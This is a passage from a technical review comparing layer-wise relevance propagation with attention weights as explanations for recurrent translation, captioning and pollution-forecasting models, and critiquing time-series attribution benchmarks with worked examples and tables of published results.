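3. The vector for the output word. It depends on the decoder state, the context vector and the previous output word, so the relevance again reaches both kinds of word.

They also explained the encoder's hidden states, which shows directly how the encoder mixes words. In a phrase meaning "in the last two years", the forward encoder's state at "nian" ("years") drew heavily on the word before it, "liang" ("two"). In the backward encoder, a word's relevance generally fell with its distance from "nian".

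For the word "visit" in "my visit is to pray", the attention and relevance results were largely similar. The largest attention weight was on "canbai" ("visit"). The context vector's relevance was also highest for "canbai", with some for "shi" ("is"). The output word's relevance was on "canbai" and also on the earlier output "my". Attention weights can't include "my" because they cover only the source sentence.

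The two methods differed more when the translator made mistakes.

| Output word | Largest attention weight | Highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-sentence marker, produced before the translator had mentioned the house in "senate and house" | "zhong" ("house") | The end-of-sentence marker and the earlier output "senate" |
| "forge", in a sentence about transatlantic relations | "kuadaxiyang" ("cross-Atlantic") | Several source and output words |
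| "democratic", which has no counterpart in the source | "xinren" ("confidence") | The end-of-sentence marker and earlier output words |
| "about", where the translator should have produced a negation | "bu" ("not") | "bu" |

In the first case, the translator attended to the untranslated word and then stopped without translating it, which the attention weights alone don't explain. Relevance suggests that the decision to stop depended more on the end marker and on what the translator had already written. This fits Moradi and colleagues' finding that altering attention rarely changes the prediction of an end marker. Attention and relevance don't necessarily contradict each other here, because the backward encoder reads the sentence from its end and can carry information from the end marker into the hidden state at "zhong".

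Relevance was less helpful in the last case. Both relevance and attention were highest for "bu", but the translator still left out the negation. Ding and colleagues suggest that the earlier output "will talk" had the most influence on the next word, which the relevance values don't show.

These are case studies, and Ding and colleagues give no score for how well either method explains the translator. They did not test whether removing the highlighted words changes the output. They observe that the translator is more likely to produce an unrelated word when many words have high relevance, but they don't report how often this happens.

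Their starting point causes another problem, because the relevance of all the words adds up to the sum of the vector's elements, not to the score of the output word. Suppose a word adds 0.8 to one element of the decoder state and −0.7 to another. Its relevance is only 0.1, but if the output layer subtracts the second element from the first, the word has raised the score by 1.5. Arras and colleagues avoided this by starting from the score of the class they wanted to explain.

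### Dividing a product in proportion to its factors

GRUs multiply gates by signals, as LSTMs do, and Ding and colleagues divide the relevance of each product in proportion to the values of its factors:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = \frac{g}{g+s}\,R_{\text{product}}, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = \frac{s}{g+s}\,R_{\text{product}}$$

The table shows this rule applied to four products of a gate $g$ and a signal $s$, with the relevance of each product set equal to its value.

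| Gate | Signal | Product | Gate's relevance | Signal's relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.25 (69%) | 0.11 (31%) |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 (71%) | 0.11 (29%) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 (90%) | 0.009 (10%) |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.36 | −0.65 (180%) | 0.29 (−80%) |

As with the moneybag in the coin game, this rule can give credit to a word that only controls what the network remembers. But the size of the credit makes little sense. A gate of 1.0 leaves the signal unchanged, yet it receives 71% of the relevance. A gate of 0.9 receives more when the signal is weak than when it is strong, although it scales both by the same factor. In the last row, the signal makes the product negative but receives positive relevance, so a map could show a word as supporting an output that it opposed. Signals in a GRU range from −1 to 1, so negative ones are common.

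Arras and colleagues later tested this rule on LSTMs, and in the subtraction task it spread relevance almost evenly over relevant and irrelevant inputs. That may partly explain why Ding and colleagues found high relevance on most of the available words when explaining decoder states. They interpreted this pattern as a property of the translation model. Repeating their analysis with the signal-take-all rule would show how much of the pattern comes from the rule they used.

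### Treating the attention weights as fixed

The context vector is also a sum of products, each an attention weight times a hidden state. Applying LRP to an attention model therefore requires a rule for the weights. Ding and colleagues don't describe a rule for the softmax. They trace the context vector only to source words, although earlier output words also influence the weights.

The simpler choice is to treat the attention weights as fixed coefficients, as if training had set them. The epsilon rule then divides the relevance of each element $k$ of the context vector in proportion to the weighted hidden states:

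$$R_{i,k} = \frac{\alpha_i h_{i,k}}{c_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c_k)}\,R_k$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, this rule gives the hidden states in the earlier three-step example contributions of 0.07, 0.60 and −0.20, exactly as in the original table. Relevance therefore includes the readout, which an attention heatmap omits, and can be positive or negative. The backward pass then continues through the encoder and divides each hidden state's share among the inputs that contributed to it. In principle, relevance propagation thus addresses both assumptions behind reading attention weights as an explanation.

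LRP can also explain different outputs at the same step. A translation model's attention weights are the same whether we ask why it chose "accessible" or why it didn't choose "available", but LRP can start from the score of either word. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) makes the same point about classifiers, where attention doesn't distinguish one class from another.

Treating the attention weights as constants means that an input receives no relevance for its effect on those weights. RETAIN's contribution formula has the same limitation. Suppose a sales forecasting model uses the day of the week only to decide whether to attend to yesterday or to the same day last week. Changing the day could greatly change the forecast, yet the day would receive no relevance.

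### Passing relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues instead propagate relevance through the attention weights to the activations that determine them. They designed their method for Transformers, but its two main rules also apply to an LSTM with attention.

The first rule divides the relevance of each product of weight and hidden state equally between the two factors. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could go from zero to their actual values. The second rule passes the relevance of the weights back to the attention scores $e_i$:

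$$R(e_i) = e_i\left(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_j R(\alpha_j)\right)$$

The subtraction reflects competition among the steps, since raising one score takes weight from all the others. In the three-step example, scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 produce the attention weights, and the rules give these results:

| Step | Attention weight | Relevance with fixed weights | Hidden state's half | Relevance of the score |
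|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.035 | −0.252 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.100 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.235 | −0.077 |

The first step's hidden state has a small positive relevance, but its attention score has a large negative relevance because it draws attention away from the second step. This agrees with the earlier deletion test, in which removing the first step raised the output. LRP with fixed attention weights can't show this effect.

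However, the relevance no longer adds up to the output. The hidden states and scores together receive 0.158, about a third of 0.47. The rest goes to a hidden bias. A softmax over $N$ steps gives each step a weight of $1/N$ even when every score is zero, so part of each weight doesn't come from any score. Achtibat and colleagues regard the relevance of this bias as preserved, but in this example it leaves most of the forecast unassigned for someone who wants to divide it among past readings.

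The table below gives some of Achtibat and colleagues' results for large language models. For the faithfulness scores in the first two columns, they removed words from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's confidence. A higher score is better, and random rankings score about zero. The last two columns show how often the highest-ranked word was part of the correct answer to a question. This tests plausibility, though they acknowledge the test isn't exact because a model may also use other words.

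| Method | Film reviews, LLaMa 2 | Next word, LLaMa 2 | Answers, Mixtral | Answers, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP through the softmax | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |
| LRP with fixed weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Attention combined over layers | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% | 2% |
| The same, multiplied by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |

The version of LRP with fixed weights comes from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which identified attention and normalisation layers as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Both versions of LRP did far better than attention alone. Multiplying attention by gradients closed much of the gap, as it had in Liu and colleagues' tests on smaller models.

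The Flan-T5 column is probably the closest guide for an LSTM encoder-decoder, because Flan-T5 is also an encoder-decoder. Passing relevance through the softmax raised its hit rate by only three points. Mixtral gained 46 points, but Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to additional layers, absent from an LSTM, that choose among parts of the network. Holding the attention weights fixed may therefore lose little on average, though it could still fail badly on a forecaster like the one that uses the day of the week to direct its attention.

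The equal split also calls for caution in LSTMs, because it did no better than chance at finding important words when Arras and colleagues applied it to the gates. Part of the reason may be the next step of the backward pass. A gate outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so, like a softmax, it has a hidden bias, but ordinary LRP passes all the gate's relevance to the units that feed it. An LSTM with attention could use signal-take-all for the gates and the softmax rule for attention, and removing inputs would test whether the combination works.

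Later papers modify these rules further. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions overlook the position codes that mark the order of a Transformer's inputs, and so violate conservation. An LSTM processes its inputs in order and normally has no such codes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that machine-learning software records during the forward pass. Each operation receives all its incoming relevance before passing it on, so the method doesn't depend on a particular arrangement of layers and could suit forecasting models that combine LSTMs and attention in unusual ways.

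The name "LRP" can therefore refer to quite different calculations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions for Transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. In forecasting, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version that multiplies each input by a modified gradient, then averages the absolute relevance over many samples. This average shows which inputs matter to the forecaster in general, but it loses the signs and doesn't explain any single forecast.

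### Image captions

*Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) compares LRP with attention in models with LSTM decoders. A convolutional network turns an image into a grid of vectors, one per region. The decoder attends to these regions as it writes a caption, and can also attend to a vector that contains only information from the text so far. This text vector receives weight $\beta$, and the image regions together receive $1-\beta$.

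Sun and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed and give no relevance to the LSTM gates. For each word in a caption, LRP assigns relevance to the pixels and to the earlier words. Attention weights are easier to use as explanations here than with an LSTM encoder, because no recurrence mixes the image regions before the decoder attends to them.

In one example, a model described "a man in a suit". LRP highlighted his shoulder, collar and tie knot, while attention spread to his sleeves and chest. The model wrote "shirt" instead of "suit" when Sun and colleagues covered the upper part of the picture, but still wrote "suit" when they covered the lower part. They call this evidence anecdotal, but covering parts of the picture tests whether the model used what LRP highlighted.

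They also tested whether LRP finds the earlier words that matter, which Ding and colleagues had not done for "my" and "visit". For each word in a caption, they deleted the three earlier words with the highest LRP relevance and checked whether the word's probability fell. In a model with two LSTMs, it fell for 71% of function words and 55% of object words, compared with 17% and 12% when they deleted random words. In a model with one LSTM, it fell for 90 to 92% of words with LRP and 78 to 84% with random deletions. Gradients did about as well as LRP, so the advantage over attention comes from scoring the earlier words, which both methods do.

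Another measure, correctness, is the share of positive relevance, or of attention weight, that falls inside a box drawn around the object. In two models, with more than 5,000 correctly named objects each, attention scored lower than every other method. LRP's finer resolution can't be the whole explanation, since Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to score the same coarse regions as attention, also scored higher. But correctness measures plausibility. If a model recognises a surfboard partly from the wave beneath it, a faithful map should also highlight the wave, which would lower its score.

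Captioning models sometimes name objects that aren't in the picture. For example, 65% of the shirts one model mentioned weren't in the picture, probably because about a quarter of the training images had "shirt" in their captions. Sun and colleagues expected such words to get less support from the image, so they tested whether each method's image scores could separate invented objects from real ones. The final version of the paper includes 1,027 correct and 715 invented object words. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and higher values mean better separation.

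| Summary of the image scores | LRP | Grad-CAM | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.602 | 0.594 | 0.560 |
| Median | 0.582 | 0.573 | 0.514 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.531 |
| Maximum | 0.517 | 0.558 | 0.517 |

LRP did better than attention on three of the four summaries, but even its best result is only a weak signal. The model's own weight on the image, $1-\beta$, scored 0.6005 without any backward pass, almost the same as LRP's 0.6022. An earlier version of the paper, which used the model with two LSTMs and a different selection of words, had a larger gap, with 0.64 for LRP, 0.54 for $1-\beta$ and 0.53 for attention. The gap between LRP and $1-\beta$ therefore depends a lot on the model and the words. Attention over the regions did worse than LRP in both versions.

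Sun and colleagues then used LRP to reduce these errors. During further training, they strengthened the features that supported each predicted word and weakened those that opposed it. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, one LSTM model trained this way reached an average precision of 54.47 on common objects, compared with 52.95 after ordinary further training. Overall caption quality did not improve. The gain suggests that the relevance values contain useful information, but it doesn't show that LRP was necessary, because Sun and colleagues did not try the same training with attention weights.

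### The source sentence and earlier outputs

LRP can also measure how much of a prediction comes from the source sentence and how much from the output so far. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) does this for English-French Transformers by setting the total relevance of each prediction to 1 and adding up the shares of the source words and the earlier output words separately. Attention weights over the source can't provide this division, because they always sum to 1 over the source words alone.

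Voita and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share of relevance fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. This supports Ding and colleagues' account of the translation that ended too early, though in a different architecture. When Voita and colleagues replaced the start of the translation with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share also fell sharply, even when they supplied only one wrong word. Translation models trained on more data relied more on the source.

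These shares depend on a version of LRP that counts only positive contributions. In the three-step example, the contributions of 0.07, 0.60 and −0.20 would become shares of 10%, 90% and 0%, so the step that lowered the output would seem not to matter. Voita and colleagues chose this version because heatmaps that included negative contributions didn't show reasonable patterns, which is a judgement of plausibility. Achtibat and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it was numerically unstable in their preliminary tests.

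The same division would be useful for an LSTM forecaster that feeds each forecast into the next step. A translation model passes on only the word it chose, so Voita and colleagues stop the backward pass at the earlier output words and treat them as inputs. A numerical forecast enters the next step unchanged, so the backward pass could also continue through it to the past readings. Stopping at the earlier forecast would show how much the model relies on its own output, which matters if errors build up over the forecast period, while continuing would show which readings the later forecast was based on.

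## Relevance propagation in a pollution forecaster without attention

Mirzavand Borujeni, Arras and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable sequence-to-sequence GRU neural network for pollution forecasting*, applied LRP to a GRU encoder-decoder that feeds its own numerical forecasts into later steps. The model has no attention layer, so there are no attention weights to inspect. Two of the paper's four authors, Arras and Samek, helped develop LRP for LSTMs, so this is not an outside evaluation of the method.

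### How the forecaster works

The encoder reads 168 hours of past data from a measuring station in Germany. The decoder then forecasts coarse particulate matter (PM10), nitrogen monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and ozone for each of the next 48 hours. For each hour, the decoder receives the weather forecast, the date and time, the station number and its own pollution forecasts for the previous hour. The encoder and the decoder each have two GRU layers with 1,024 units. The training data came from 22 stations between 2010 and 2020, and the average error on validation data was 3.73 micrograms per cubic metre.

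Two design choices make the forecasts easier to explain. The output layer has no bias, because LRP would not assign a bias's share of the forecast to any input. The hour of the day is encoded as 24 separate inputs, where an earlier version used sine and cosine, so the relevance of 8 a.m. is a single number.

### Tracing one forecast back to its inputs

A GRU computes its hidden state as

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

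where $n_t$ is the new candidate state and $z_t$ is the update gate, which sets how much of the old state survives. To explain the ozone forecast for the third hour, LRP works backwards as follows:

1. The ozone output starts with a relevance equal to the forecast concentration. The other three outputs start with zero.
2. The output layers pass this relevance to the decoder's hidden state at hour 3.
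3. The hidden state divides it between the candidate and the previous hidden state. For example, with an update gate of 0.8, a candidate of 0.5 and a previous state of 0.3, the two terms are 0.10 and 0.24. The candidate receives 29% of the relevance and the previous state 71%.
4. The candidate passes its share to the inputs for hour 3, which include the forecasts for hour 2, and to the previous hidden state.
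5. The rest travels back through hours 2 and 1 and then into the encoder, where it spreads over the 168 past hours.

The paper's maps show the earlier forecasts in their own rows. If the backward pass continues through an earlier forecast, the same relevance appears again in the inputs used to make that forecast, so adding all the rows together would count it more than once.

The update gate receives no relevance, as in the signal-take-all rule for LSTMs. This omission may matter more in a GRU, because the same gate scales both the previous state and the candidate state. If a forecast of strong wind lowered the gate, the model would rely less on earlier pollution and more on the new hour's data, but the wind would receive no relevance for that shift.

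### Checking the calculation

Mirzavand Borujeni and colleagues first checked conservation by confirming that the relevance of all the inputs added up to the forecast. For this check they spread the hidden biases' relevance evenly over the units below, but their maps use the standard version, in which the total only approximates the forecast. Conservation alone is weak evidence, as the comparison of gate rules on LSTMs showed.

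The second check was an arithmetic task, modelled on the ones Arras and colleagues used for LSTMs. A smaller encoder-decoder with 128 units per layer read five past inputs and three later ones, all random numbers between −2 and 3. It had to halve the sum of the past inputs and then add the later inputs one at a time. For the final output, each past input should therefore receive half its value as relevance and each later input its full value.

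Suppose each input is a single number. If the past inputs are 2, −1, 3, 0 and 1, they contribute 2.5 to the output, and later inputs of 1, −2 and 0.5 bring it to 2.0. The correct relevance is then 1, −0.5, 1.5, 0 and 0.5 for the past inputs and 1, −2 and 0.5 for the later ones. In the example that Mirzavand Borujeni and colleagues show, LRP came close to the correct values, including the negative ones.

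This is good evidence that their code passes relevance correctly from the decoder into the encoder, but weaker evidence about pollution forecasts. The task is a weighted sum in which every input contributes and the order within each group doesn't matter, so, like the addition task for LSTMs, it is probably so easy that a poor method could do as well as a good one.

### High levels of nitrogen monoxide and ozone

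The researchers selected 4,800 forecasts for each pollutant, taking the 200 highest at each of the first 24 forecast hours, and averaged each input's positive relevance across them. The results therefore exclude ordinary forecasts, the second day of the forecast, and anything that lowered a forecast.

For high nitrogen monoxide, the most relevant inputs were the hour of the day and the forecasts of wind speed, temperature and humidity. The hours around 7 and 8 a.m. contributed most, which fits morning traffic. For high ozone, the most relevant inputs were the forecasts of temperature and humidity. The hour mattered less overall, but the hours from noon to 5 p.m. contributed more than others. The table shows the average values of these inputs.

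| Input | All data | High nitrogen monoxide forecasts | High ozone forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10.5°C | 2.5°C | 26.3°C |
| Humidity | 77.5% | 85% | 57% |
| Wind speed (Beaufort scale) | 3.6 | 2 | not among the top inputs |

Most of these results agree with what atmospheric scientists know. Weak wind lets nitrogen monoxide build up, cold air can trap it near the ground, and sunlight drives the formation of ozone. The exception is the link between high humidity and nitrogen monoxide. Mirzavand Borujeni and colleagues found no support for it in the literature and advise caution.

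This agreement makes the maps plausible, but it isn't evidence that they are faithful. Temperature and humidity would also stand out in a table of correlations between weather and ozone, which can be made without examining the model. Domain knowledge could also fit several different maps. The researchers explain the relevance of temperature and humidity for ozone mainly as signs of strong sunlight. But the model also receives a sunshine forecast, a more direct sign, which isn't among the top inputs they list. If it had ranked first, that would have agreed with domain knowledge at least as well.

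The same applies to their analysis of wind direction at one station in Bielefeld, which used 71 forecasts of high nitrogen monoxide. The two most relevant wind directions matched the directions of an airport and a power plant. Those may well be the sources, but the researchers looked for sources after seeing the directions, and a city has traffic or industry on most sides.

### Whether a high or a low value was responsible

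A relevance map for nitrogen monoxide can show that temperature raised the forecast without showing whether the day was hot or cold, because relevance depends on the product of an input and a weight, and two negative numbers have a positive product. The researchers rescaled temperature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, 2.5°C is about −1.1 and 18.5°C is about 1.1. The cold day with a weight of −1 and the warm day with a weight of 1 therefore both contribute about 1.1, and their maps look the same.

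The rescaling also gives an input at exactly its average a value of 0, so that input receives no relevance, whatever its weight. The maps therefore show how far unusual values moved a forecast, and an average temperature can't appear in them as a reason for the forecast.

Mirzavand Borujeni and colleagues use the averages in the table to infer the missing direction of effect. This works well for ozone, where the average temperature is more than two standard deviations above normal, but less well for nitrogen dioxide, where the average is 15°C. They call this "moderately high" and have trouble explaining it, because earlier work had linked nitrogen dioxide to temperatures below 5°C or above 20°C. They suggest that soil microbes might be involved. But the temperatures for these forecasts have a standard deviation of 9.6°C, compared with 7.4°C in the full data. A mixture of cold and hot days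 would produce both the average and the wider spread, and would agree with the earlier work. Plotting each forecast's temperature against its relevance would settle this. Changing the temperature and rerunning the model would be even better, because it would show directly whether the forecast rises or falls.

### Removing the encoder

The paper's most informative experiment tests a prediction drawn from the maps. Among the past data, only the PM10 readings had much relevance, so the researchers trained a new model with only the decoder. It received the last PM10 reading in its first step, but no other pollution measurements and no earlier weather.

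| Model | Average error (micrograms per cubic metre) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 3.73 | 17.6 hours |
| Decoder only | 4.63 | 7.5 hours |

Mirzavand Borujeni and colleagues call the increase in error slight, and the new model is still usable and takes less than half as long to train. But its error is 24% higher, which is a large increase from removing data that the maps marked as barely relevant. The maps correctly indicated that a model can make usable forecasts without a week of history, but it would probably be wrong to conclude from them that the history is useless.

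The gap has several possible explanations. The maps cover only the highest forecasts on the first day, and history may matter more for ordinary ones. The decoder-only model doesn't receive the latest ozone or nitrogen readings, which would presumably help in the first few hours. The data split may also have favoured the encoder. The researchers made more than a million sequences of 216 hours from 22 stations, which have about two million hours of data over 11 years. The sequences must overlap heavily, and the researchers assigned them to training and validation at random. A model given 168 past hours is more likely to recognise a stretch it trained on.

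They also ran two smaller tests. In one, they removed five past inputs with low relevance: the year, the weekday, the marker for days off work, sunshine and rain. In the other, they removed the station number. Neither change altered the error for any pollutant by more than 0.02. These results fit the maps much better, though the first result was partly guaranteed because the decoder still receives the date and the marker for days off.

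None of this proves what the original model used, because a retrained model can learn to get the same information from other inputs. Suppose the original relied heavily on yesterday's temperature. A new model without it could use today's temperature forecast, which is usually similar, and do just as well. Someone who looked only at the error would wrongly conclude that the original had ignored yesterday's temperature. Retraining tests whether the task needs an input, but an explanation should show whether the original model used it. Madsen and colleagues' retraining test on text classifiers has the same limitation.

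One could test the original model by keeping its trained weights, replacing the past week's data with a week from another period, and measuring how much the forecasts change. This might create an unlikely combination of past and future weather, but it would not involve a second model. It would also help to remove the inputs that gradient × input or a simple correlation ranks as unimportant. If this reduced accuracy as little as removing the inputs LRP ranks as unimportant, the experiment would give no particular reason to use LRP.

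### Importance that fades with time

The past week may also have received so little relevance because importance scores for LSTMs fade towards the start of a sequence, as Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They used the size of the gradient as their score. For an early input, the gradient contains a product with one factor per later step. Each factor includes a forget gate, which is below 1, so the score shrinks with distance. Their simplified formula also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh curve at every step, which overstates the fading because the memory passes from step to step without going through either.

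The test used sequences of 100 steps that contained random noise and a block of signal. The LSTM had to classify the signal as positive or negative. The table compares an ordinary LSTM with one that receives, at each step, an attention-weighted summary of all the inputs so far. Overlap measures how well the gradient map matches the signal, from 0 to 1.

| Position of the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | LSTM with attention to inputs: accuracy | LSTM with attention to inputs: overlap |
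|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 steps | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle 40 steps | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Last 30 steps | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

In the first row, the LSTM's accuracy of 53.4% was close to chance, so the map was correct to give the early signal no importance. The second row shows a real failure of the gradient, because the LSTM clearly used the middle signal and the map missed it. The overlap score may exaggerate this failure, because it compares the size of the gradients with the size of the inputs, so small gradients in exactly the right place would also score close to zero. But in an example from this dataset, the map highlighted only the last few steps.

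More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the LSTM had to identify from brain scans which task a person was doing. When Ismail and colleagues removed the 10% of inputs ranked highest by the LSTM's own gradient map, the LSTM's accuracy fell by 2%. It fell by 6% when they instead removed the inputs ranked highest for the model with attention to inputs. In a version where a rest period followed the task, more than 70% of the LSTM's top inputs came from the rest period, although models trained only on rest data did no better than chance.

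Ismail and colleagues did not test LRP. They chose the plain gradient to represent more complex methods, citing a proof that LRP with the epsilon rule amounts to backpropagation with a modified gradient. The modification could matter here, because LRP loses less than the gradient does when a strong signal pushes units close to their limits. LRP also divides the whole output among the parts of the final memory, so if most of that memory came from the middle of the sequence, most of the relevance should go there. On the other hand, LRP's formula for a single memory cell contains the same product of forget gates. I would expect LRP to do better than the gradient on the middle signal, but this is a guess that still needs to be tested.

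In the pollution forecaster, relevance passes through the decoder and then through up to 168 encoder steps. The low relevance of the past week could correctly show that the model retained little information from most of that week, or it could be partly an artifact of the method. We can't use the 24% increase in error to distinguish these explanations, because it comes from a different model.

### Benchmarks with many inputs per time step

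A later benchmark suggests a different weakness. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 artificial datasets, each with 50 variables over 50 time steps, and recorded which values contained the signal. They trained LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers to classify the sequences, then compared ten scoring methods with a random ranking, reporting results for models with more than 95% accuracy. They removed inputs by replacing them with new draws from the process that had generated the noise, which avoids the unrealistic inputs that weaken many removal tests.

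For LSTMs, removing the inputs the methods ranked highest did not clearly lower accuracy faster than removing random inputs. Across all the networks, the methods often found the right time steps but then highlighted nearly every variable at those steps, whether or not it contained signal. The maps were much better when each series had only one variable.

This matters for the pollution maps because their main findings are about variables, such as temperature and humidity in the same hour. A forecaster that reads a single series, such as past electricity demand, may be easier to explain. However, the ten methods did not include LRP; the closest was DeepLIFT, which did about as well as LRP in Poerner and colleagues' tests on text. The networks also classified whole sequences rather than forecasting. As the researchers point out, a model may not need every value that contains the signal, so a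 method can miss some of them and still be faithful.

The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any scoring method. It blanks out each time step in turn, recalculates the whole map and records how much the map changes. For the steps with large changes, it does the same with each variable and multiplies the two results. For a convolutional network on one dataset, this raised the gradient's score from 0.331 to 0.399 out of 1, on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the maps were still poor. The remedy also needs a new map for every blanked step, so LRP would lose the advantage of needing only one backward pass.

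*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) instead uses a removal method called WinIT, which allows for delayed effects. To calculate the importance of a variable's 10 a.m. value, WinIT measures the effect of removing the variable from 10 a.m. onwards and subtracts the effect of removing it from 11 a.m. onwards.

### Dependence between time steps

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026), the most recent criticism, argues that when the values in a series depend on one another, standard scores confuse direct effects with effects that pass through another time step. If the temperature at 1 p.m. affects the temperature at 2 p.m., and the model uses only the 2 p.m. value, the 1 p.m. value should get no credit.

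The paper tests this on three simple formulas that forecast the next value from two earlier ones, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

- $f_1 = \beta x_2$ uses only the second value.
- $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$ uses both.
- $f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$ contains both, but in its data $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. The bracket is therefore always zero, and $f_3$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$.

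The table shows some of the scores for $x_1$. Dynamask, like WinIT, was designed for time series. It learns which values it can blur without changing the prediction.

| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by the paper's definition | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime (another method based on Shapley values) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
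| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results support the argument less than the paper's title suggests. Gradients and TimeSHAP correctly ignored $x_1$ in $f_1$, although the paper's theory predicts that TimeSHAP would attribute importance to it. Their only errors are on $f_3$, and whether those are errors depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the sensor failed at the first time step, the two values would no longer match and $f_3$ would give a different forecast from $f_1$, which an engineer would want to know. The methods that avoided this supposed error, WinIT and Dynamask, missed or almost missed the real effect of $x_1$ in $f_2$.

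The paper does not test LRP, or any trained network, but its third formula shows a problem that LRP would have. Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so the forecast is 1. A network could calculate this in one step as $1.5x_2 - 0.25x_1$, and LRP would then give 1.5 to $x_2$ and −0.5 to $x_1$. Another network could first calculate the difference $x_2 - 0.5x_1$ in a separate unit, then add half of it to $x_2$. The difference is zero here, so that unit would have no relevance to pass on, and LRP would give 1 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_1$. The two networks give the same forecast for every possible input, but LRP assigns different relevances to their inputs. Neighbouring hours of weather are nearly as predictable from one another as $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the exact division of relevance between them in a pollution map is probably unreliable. The total for a few neighbouring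 hours should be more reliable, since the total in this example is 1 for both networks.

The paper is also inconsistent about the cause of the problem. The abstract attributes it to how methods calculate their scores, not to the use of one number per input. A later section attributes it to the representation, because a single number can't record which other variables an effect depends on. The paper proposes a larger table instead, with an entry for every combination of input variable, forecast variable and time lag. LRP could fill in this table for the pollution forecaster with 192 backward passes, one for each pollutant at each forecast hour. But the entries would still have the problem in the example above, and the paper leaves open how to find a method that meets its conditions.

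### Other recurrent models and the missing comparison

Researchers have also applied LRP to other recurrent models. Mirzavand Borujeni and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2022), who used LRP to select a subset of the inputs to a forecaster of fine particulate matter. A model retrained on that subset did about as well as the original. This is further evidence that relevance is useful for choosing inputs, though it has the same limits as any retraining test. *XNAP* (2020) applies LRP to an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process, and *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* applies it to GRUs and LSTMs that recognise people's movements from sensor data. The models in both papers predict categories rather than quantities.

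No published study seems to have compared attention and LRP on the same recurrent forecaster. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Pollutant Load Forecasting*, a bachelor's thesis by Reuschenberg (2021), describes the closest counterpart to the pollution model, a GRU encoder-decoder with attention. It also forecasts pollution 48 hours ahead, for stations in North Rhine-Westphalia, where many of the LRP study's stations are. LRP can pass through an attention layer, so both methods could explain the same forecast from a model like this one. Replacing the past hours that each method ranks highest, and separately the most recent hours as a baseline, would show which ranking better predicts how the forecast changes.
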